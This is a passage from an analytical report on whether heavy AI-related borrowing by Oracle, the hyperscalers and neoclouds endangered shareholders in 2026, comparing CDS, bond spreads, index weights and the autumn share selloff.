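The findings are compatible because Hilscher and colleagues measured what usually happens, while Acharya and Johnson found an exception among troubled companies with many bank lenders. *The Co-movement of Credit Default Swap, Bond and Stock Markets* (Norden and Weber, 2009), a study of 58 companies, also found that shares usually moved first. For most companies, a shareholder who waits for the CDS price to rise will usually learn of bad news after the share price has fallen.

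Oracle fits the exception better than the other hyperscalers. It has the weakest credit rating of the group, and dozens of banks lend to projects that depend on it and see information that shareholders don't. But in the summer of 2026, the price of its CDS did not clearly rise before its shares fell. By July 6, Oracle's shares had fallen on 18 of the previous 22 trading days, 赵 reports, while its CDS price did not close above its March record until mid-July.

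Oracle's CDS prices gave an earlier warning about its credit rating. They had more than quadrupled by March 2026, over three months before S&P cut the rating to BBB-. 赵 reports that S&P acknowledged, when it made the cut, that it had repeatedly underestimated how much Oracle would have to spend upfront. Another cut would make Oracle's debt junk at S&P, which is reason enough for shareholders to watch the CDS. CDS on Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have traded actively for only about a year, which is too short a history to test whether their prices warn of anything.

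## Whether shares and AI bonds fell together in autumn 2026

If AI debt endangers shareholders, a bad stretch for the AI boom should hurt the companies' bonds and shares together, and hurt the shares of heavy borrowers most. Such a stretch began less than two months after the Dow Jones article. Bonds and shares both fell, but shares fell much further, and some of the largest losses were at companies with little debt.

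### Why one fund can lose twice

The five hyperscalers make up about 20% of the S&P 500 by value, so anyone with an ordinary US share fund has a large stake in them. Their bonds grew from 2.67% of the Bloomberg US Corporate Index at the end of 2024 to 4.85% in November 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors*.

The two kinds of index measure different things. A share index usually weights each company by the value of its shares. A bond index weights it by the value of its bonds:

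$$w_i = \frac{B_i}{\sum_j B_j}$$

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of company *i* and *B<sub>i</sub>* is the market value of its bonds in the index. The more a company borrows, the larger its weight, even if the new debt makes it less safe. The index provider FTSE Russell calls this "debtor bias". For example, Oracle made up 1.3% of the Bloomberg index in August and Amazon made up 1.4%, according to Chief Investment Officer's *AI Debt Issuance Taking Up More Room in Bond Indexes*, although Amazon is worth several times as much and has a far better credit rating.

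Funds that track such an index have to buy the new bonds that borrowers sell. The index was worth about $7.5 trillion, so Amazon's $25 billion sale in July added roughly 0.3% to it. A tracking fund with $1.6 billion, about the size of Vanguard's, needed to buy about $5 million of the new bonds to match the index, whatever their spread.

AI has a larger weight in other indexes, partly because they count more companies. The figures below for the global and JPMorgan indexes come from interactive investor's *Bond Watch* and City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market*.

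| Index | Borrowers counted | Weight | Earlier weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg US Corporate | Five hyperscalers | 4.85% | 2.67%, end of 2024 |
| Bloomberg Global Aggregate Corporate | Technology companies | About 7.5% | Nearer 5%, mid-2025 |
| JPMorgan US Liquid Index | All AI and data center issuers | 14.5%, January 2026 | — |
| Bloomberg AA corporate bonds | AI-linked issuers, including Nvidia | 34.6% | 0.6%, 2020 |

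The last row matters to pension funds, many of which use AA bond yields to calculate what their future pensions are worth today. If an AI company whose bonds yield more than the AA average lost its AA rating and left the index, that average would fall and the pensions would look more expensive. The funds' bonds from that company would also lose value.

Investors hold bonds partly to steady a portfolio when shares fall. Farran (2026), in *AI Is Taking Over The Bond Market Too*, warned in June that portfolios could lose on both shares and bonds if enthusiasm for AI faded. City AM reports that Apollo's analysts said holdings that look diversified are increasingly "a single macro trade on AI".

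The direct overlap is small, though. A fund with 60% of its money in the S&P 500 and 40% in the Bloomberg corporate index would have 12% in hyperscaler shares and about 1.9% in hyperscaler bonds. If the shares fell 20% and the bonds 5%, the fund would lose 2.4% of its value on the shares and 0.1% on the bonds. Using JPMorgan's 14.5% for all AI issuers raises the bond loss only to 0.3%. Bonds would do serious damage only if the trouble spread to companies outside AI.

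The hyperscalers' bonds are riskier than their weight in the index suggests. Their average duration is 8.4 years, compared with 6.4 for the whole index, so the same rise in yields lowers their price by about 30% more. A downgrade could also force sales. Hedgeweek reports an estimate that investment-grade indexes would drop about $94 billion of Oracle bonds if the company were downgraded to junk. Bloomberg uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so a downgrade by S&P alone would not remove the bonds from its indexes if Moody's and Fitch kept Oracle at investment grade.

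### August to December, side by side

The Nasdaq Composite kept rising after the August warning and reached a record on October 6, almost seven weeks later, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). An investor who sold on August 20 would have missed the last part of the rise.

Until then, AI bonds and shares had been moving in opposite directions. Spreads on hyperscaler bonds more than doubled in the year to August and were probably wider still in September, while the Nasdaq climbed. That fits an oversupply of bonds better than investors' worries about AI's prospects, which should have hurt shares too.

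From early October, both got worse. In the table, spreads are in basis points.

| Date, 2026 | Shares | AI debt | Spread on all US investment-grade bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | — | Hyperscaler bonds due 2035: 105 | — |
| September | Nasdaq down 147 points on September 14 | AI-related bonds: 115 | 78 |
| October 6–8 | Nasdaq record on October 6 | Investors sell SpaceX bonds | — |
| October 14 | CoreWeave falls sharply | CoreWeave bonds fall sharply; Oracle CDS at 2.88% | — |
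| October 22–23 | Nasdaq's worst day since June | SpaceX bond due 2046: 279 | 87 |
| October 29–30 | Alphabet down 13%, then Nasdaq down over 3.5% | New ten-year Microsoft bond: 65 | — |
| November 4–5 | Nasdaq down 5.5% on November 5 | CoreWeave CDS at a record | 89 on November 4 |
| November 23–25 | Nvidia up 31%, then down over 6% | Oracle CDS at 3.56% | — |
| November 30 | Chip index down a quarter in two months | — | High 70s |
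| December 4 | Nasdaq at 24,187 after another fall | Oracle CDS at 3.85% | — |

CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* attributes the September 14 drop in tech stocks to AI executives' call for slower development rather than to debt. The Nasdaq set its record three weeks later.

The Nasdaq closed at 24,315 on November 5, about 12% below its record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The S&P 500 fell 4.4% that day, according to Wallstreetcn's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026). Xinhua's December 4 figure is only about 0.5% below the Nasdaq's November 5 close, so the index had recovered a little in between and then lost the gain.

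Corporate bonds as a whole lost very little. EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* reports that investment-grade spreads widened by 11 basis points while the S&P 500 fell almost 10% from its peak. For bonds with a duration of 6.4, that widening causes a loss of about 0.7%. Even after the rise, spreads were narrower than they had been about three quarters of the time since the global financial crisis. Goldman Sachs calculated that by early November investment-grade bonds had returned 0.1% more than Treasuries in 2026, a very small reward for taking credit risk.

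AI bonds did worse than the market average. Travis King, who runs US investment-grade bonds at Voya Investment Management, said in late October that spreads still looked tight across the index but were a mess underneath (杨宸, 2026, *全球投资级企业债利差创一年半新高*). If hyperscaler spreads widened by 33 basis points, three times the market average, holders lost about 2.8% from the widening. That would be a bad two months for a bond fund, but less than a quarter of the Nasdaq's loss.

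The average spread also seems to have narrowed again in November. Goldman expected it to rise slightly above its March high of 93 basis points by early December, but Brill's figure for November 30 was in the high 70s. The two figures may come from different indexes, which can differ by a few basis points. Still, if AI's troubles had been spreading through the whole investment-grade market, the average should have kept rising. Investors appear to have kept treating AI borrowers separately, as portfolio managers had told Reuters in September. New AI bonds in November paid a concession of about 18 basis points, compared with less than seven for other companies.

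The weakest corporate borrowers fared much worse. Spreads on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the junk scale, passed 1,200 basis points in late November. But many of those companies have nothing to do with AI, so their distress is weak evidence about data centers.

Shares and AI bonds did not move together every day. Nvidia's shares jumped on November 23 after Jensen Huang, who had resigned earlier that month, returned as chief executive. A day later, hyperscaler spreads had widened enough to reverse all their narrowing during the rally, according to a social media post in Mark (2026), *Nvidia got its bounce. Credit markets aren't buying the whole story*. The post is weak evidence, but the difference makes sense because Huang's job has little effect on whether Meta or Oracle can service its debt.

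### What set off the selling

Worries about financing fit the falls in mid-October best. MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's bonds and shares both fell sharply on October 14. CoreWeave and its smaller rivals, often called "neoclouds", have borrowed heavily to build data centers. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) presents CoreWeave as an early warning for AI investments in general.

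A week later, Meta disclosed that it was considering raising "hundreds of billions of dollars" over several years. Its spending commitments had grown from about $700 billion in July to about $825 billion, and it described the financing environment as increasingly challenging. Shares sold off on October 22 (Mark, 2026, *AI spending doubts return as Nasdaq suffers its worst day since June*), as global corporate bond spreads were reaching their widest since May 2025. Borrowing plans, wider spreads and falling shares all came within a few days, the closest match that autumn to what the debt argument predicts. But rising oil prices and political turmoil in France were also pushing spreads up.

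The share falls at the end of October had more to do with earnings. Lang and Uberti's *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell 13% on October 29, their worst day on record, after growth in its search advertising slowed, partly because people were using the search engine's own AI mode. Amazon then reported plunging free cash flow and lower revenue than analysts expected. Intel's shares fell 29% in a day after it forecast a long slowdown in PC sales, partly because the AI boom had made memory chips so expensive. Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026) links the wider fall on October 30 to doubts about whether AI investments will pay off.

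Of these, only Amazon's cash flow is directly related to paying for data centers. Alphabet's and Intel's problems were in older businesses that AI had disrupted, and would have hurt shareholders even if the companies had no debt. A 13% fall in Alphabet's shares reduces its market value by roughly half a trillion dollars, more than the $309 billion of AI bonds in Bank of America's August count.

The hyperscalers kept selling bonds through all this. The five raised $67 billion in about a week before the November sell-off, bringing their 2026 total to $296 billion, above Goldman's full-year forecast. Goldman attributed this partly to borrowing brought forward from 2027. Wallstreetcn reports that in one morning Oracle used up a financing limit it had intended to last four years.

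In the midterm elections of November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters backed candidates and ballot measures that promised to restrict data centers. UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the US data center capacity due to open in 2028. Goldman estimated that local moratoriums could affect about 45% of all planned US capacity. Its economists expected little change in federal law, because a bill would need votes from both parties in the Senate and would have to survive a veto. In Oreskovic (2026), *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, the analyst Dan Ives expects growth in the industry's capex to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029.

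The pattern of losses supports the election explanation. On November 5 the Philadelphia semiconductor index fell by as much as 11.2%, and shares in companies that supply data centers with power and electrical equipment fell too. Hyperscalers lost much less, and Reuters reports that they had also avoided a sell-off in other technology shares the day before. One would expect this if investors thought fewer data centers would mean fewer orders for suppliers but lower spending for the companies that build them.

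The same reasoning distinguishes this explanation from the debt argument. A hyperscaler that can't get permission to build a data center doesn't need to borrow for it, so its bonds should benefit from the smaller supply. A neocloud doesn't benefit in the same way, because it needs revenue from new data centers to pay its existing debts. CoreWeave's CDS price reached a record on November 5.

But the election can't explain the losses that came before it. 24/7 Wall St. reports that chip shares fell more than 10% in both October and November. The Philadelphia index lost a quarter over the two months, so its October loss must have been between 10% and about 17%, and at least two fifths of the decline came before anyone voted. Investors expecting a Democratic victory could have sold early, though the reports from October mostly attribute the fall to earnings and borrowing. Nvidia's change of leadership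 also caused some of the November loss.

### Heavy and light borrowers

According to the debt argument, when two similar companies get the same bad news, the shares of the one with more debt should fall further, because debt magnifies losses. The election and earnings explanations don't imply this difference.

By this measure, four of the hyperscalers borrow lightly, while Oracle and the neoclouds borrow heavily. The fund manager M&G estimates, according to Quartz, that most hyperscalers will owe 0.4 to 0.7 times their yearly earnings even after the current wave of borrowing, compared with just under three times for the average US investment-grade company. Microsoft's October bonds were its first in dollars since 2017.

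A first comparison supports the prediction. On November 5, CoreWeave was down 12% and Nebius, another neocloud, was down 15%, while Microsoft was down 2%. The result is different when chipmakers are included. The figures below are falls during the day reported by Reuters, so closing prices may differ.

| | Borrowed heavily | Little debt for its size |
|---|---|---|
| Depends mainly on AI and chip demand | CoreWeave −12%, Nebius −15% | Nvidia −9%, AMD −15% |
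| Has other large businesses | — | Microsoft −2%, Alphabet −2%, Amazon −2.5% |

Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD owe little compared with what they are worth, yet AMD's shares fell as much as Nebius's. Dependence on AI construction predicts the size of that day's losses better than debt does. Companies in the top row lost at least 9% whether or not they had borrowed heavily, while those in the bottom row lost 2.5% or less.

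Debt could still account for part of the neoclouds' losses. Suppose the bad news had lowered the value of every AI company's assets by 2%. Shares in a company without debt would have fallen 2%. For its shares to fall 12%, a company would have to owe five sixths of what its assets are worth, assuming its lenders lost nothing. That much debt is conceivable for CoreWeave, given the implied default risk of more than 60% in October. It is impossible for AMD, so investors must have lowered their valuation of AMD's assets by far more than 2%.

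Oracle belongs in the empty square of the table because it borrows heavily and has a large, long-established software business. That makes it the most useful company to compare with Microsoft. Lenders clearly treat the two differently, since Oracle's bonds due in 2046 paid 2.5 percentage points more than Microsoft's in the autumn.

But debt alone doesn't explain Oracle's 7.8% fall on December 4. The news that day was about OpenAI's revenue, and a company with no debt would also lose value if its most important customer looked less able to pay. Oracle's borrowing makes the loss per share larger, and the prospect of a junk rating adds to it, but one day's price doesn't show how much each contributed.

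More days of data would not fully solve this problem, because companies don't take on debt at random. Oracle and CoreWeave borrow heavily because they are expanding faster than their own cash allows, often to serve a few large customers. Both would make their shares risky even without the debt. Microsoft has little debt because its older businesses bring in a lot of cash, which also protects its shares in a slump. If the shares of heavy borrowers fall further, the cause could be their debt, the weaker business behind it, or both.

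There are also very few companies to compare. At the same point in the day on November 5, Meta was down 3.4% and Microsoft 2.8%, according to Oreskovic. That matches the order of their credit spreads, but a 0.6-point gap in one afternoon's trading could easily be chance. Alphabet's record fall a week earlier counts against the pattern, since the company is rated AA+.

Ranking companies by their own debt also misses the harm that other companies' borrowing can do to a company with no debt. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave buy chips with borrowed money. When CoreWeave's bonds fall and its next loan becomes more expensive, it may order less from Nvidia, and the lost sales would hurt Nvidia's shareholders. In the table, that loss would appear in the column for companies with little debt.
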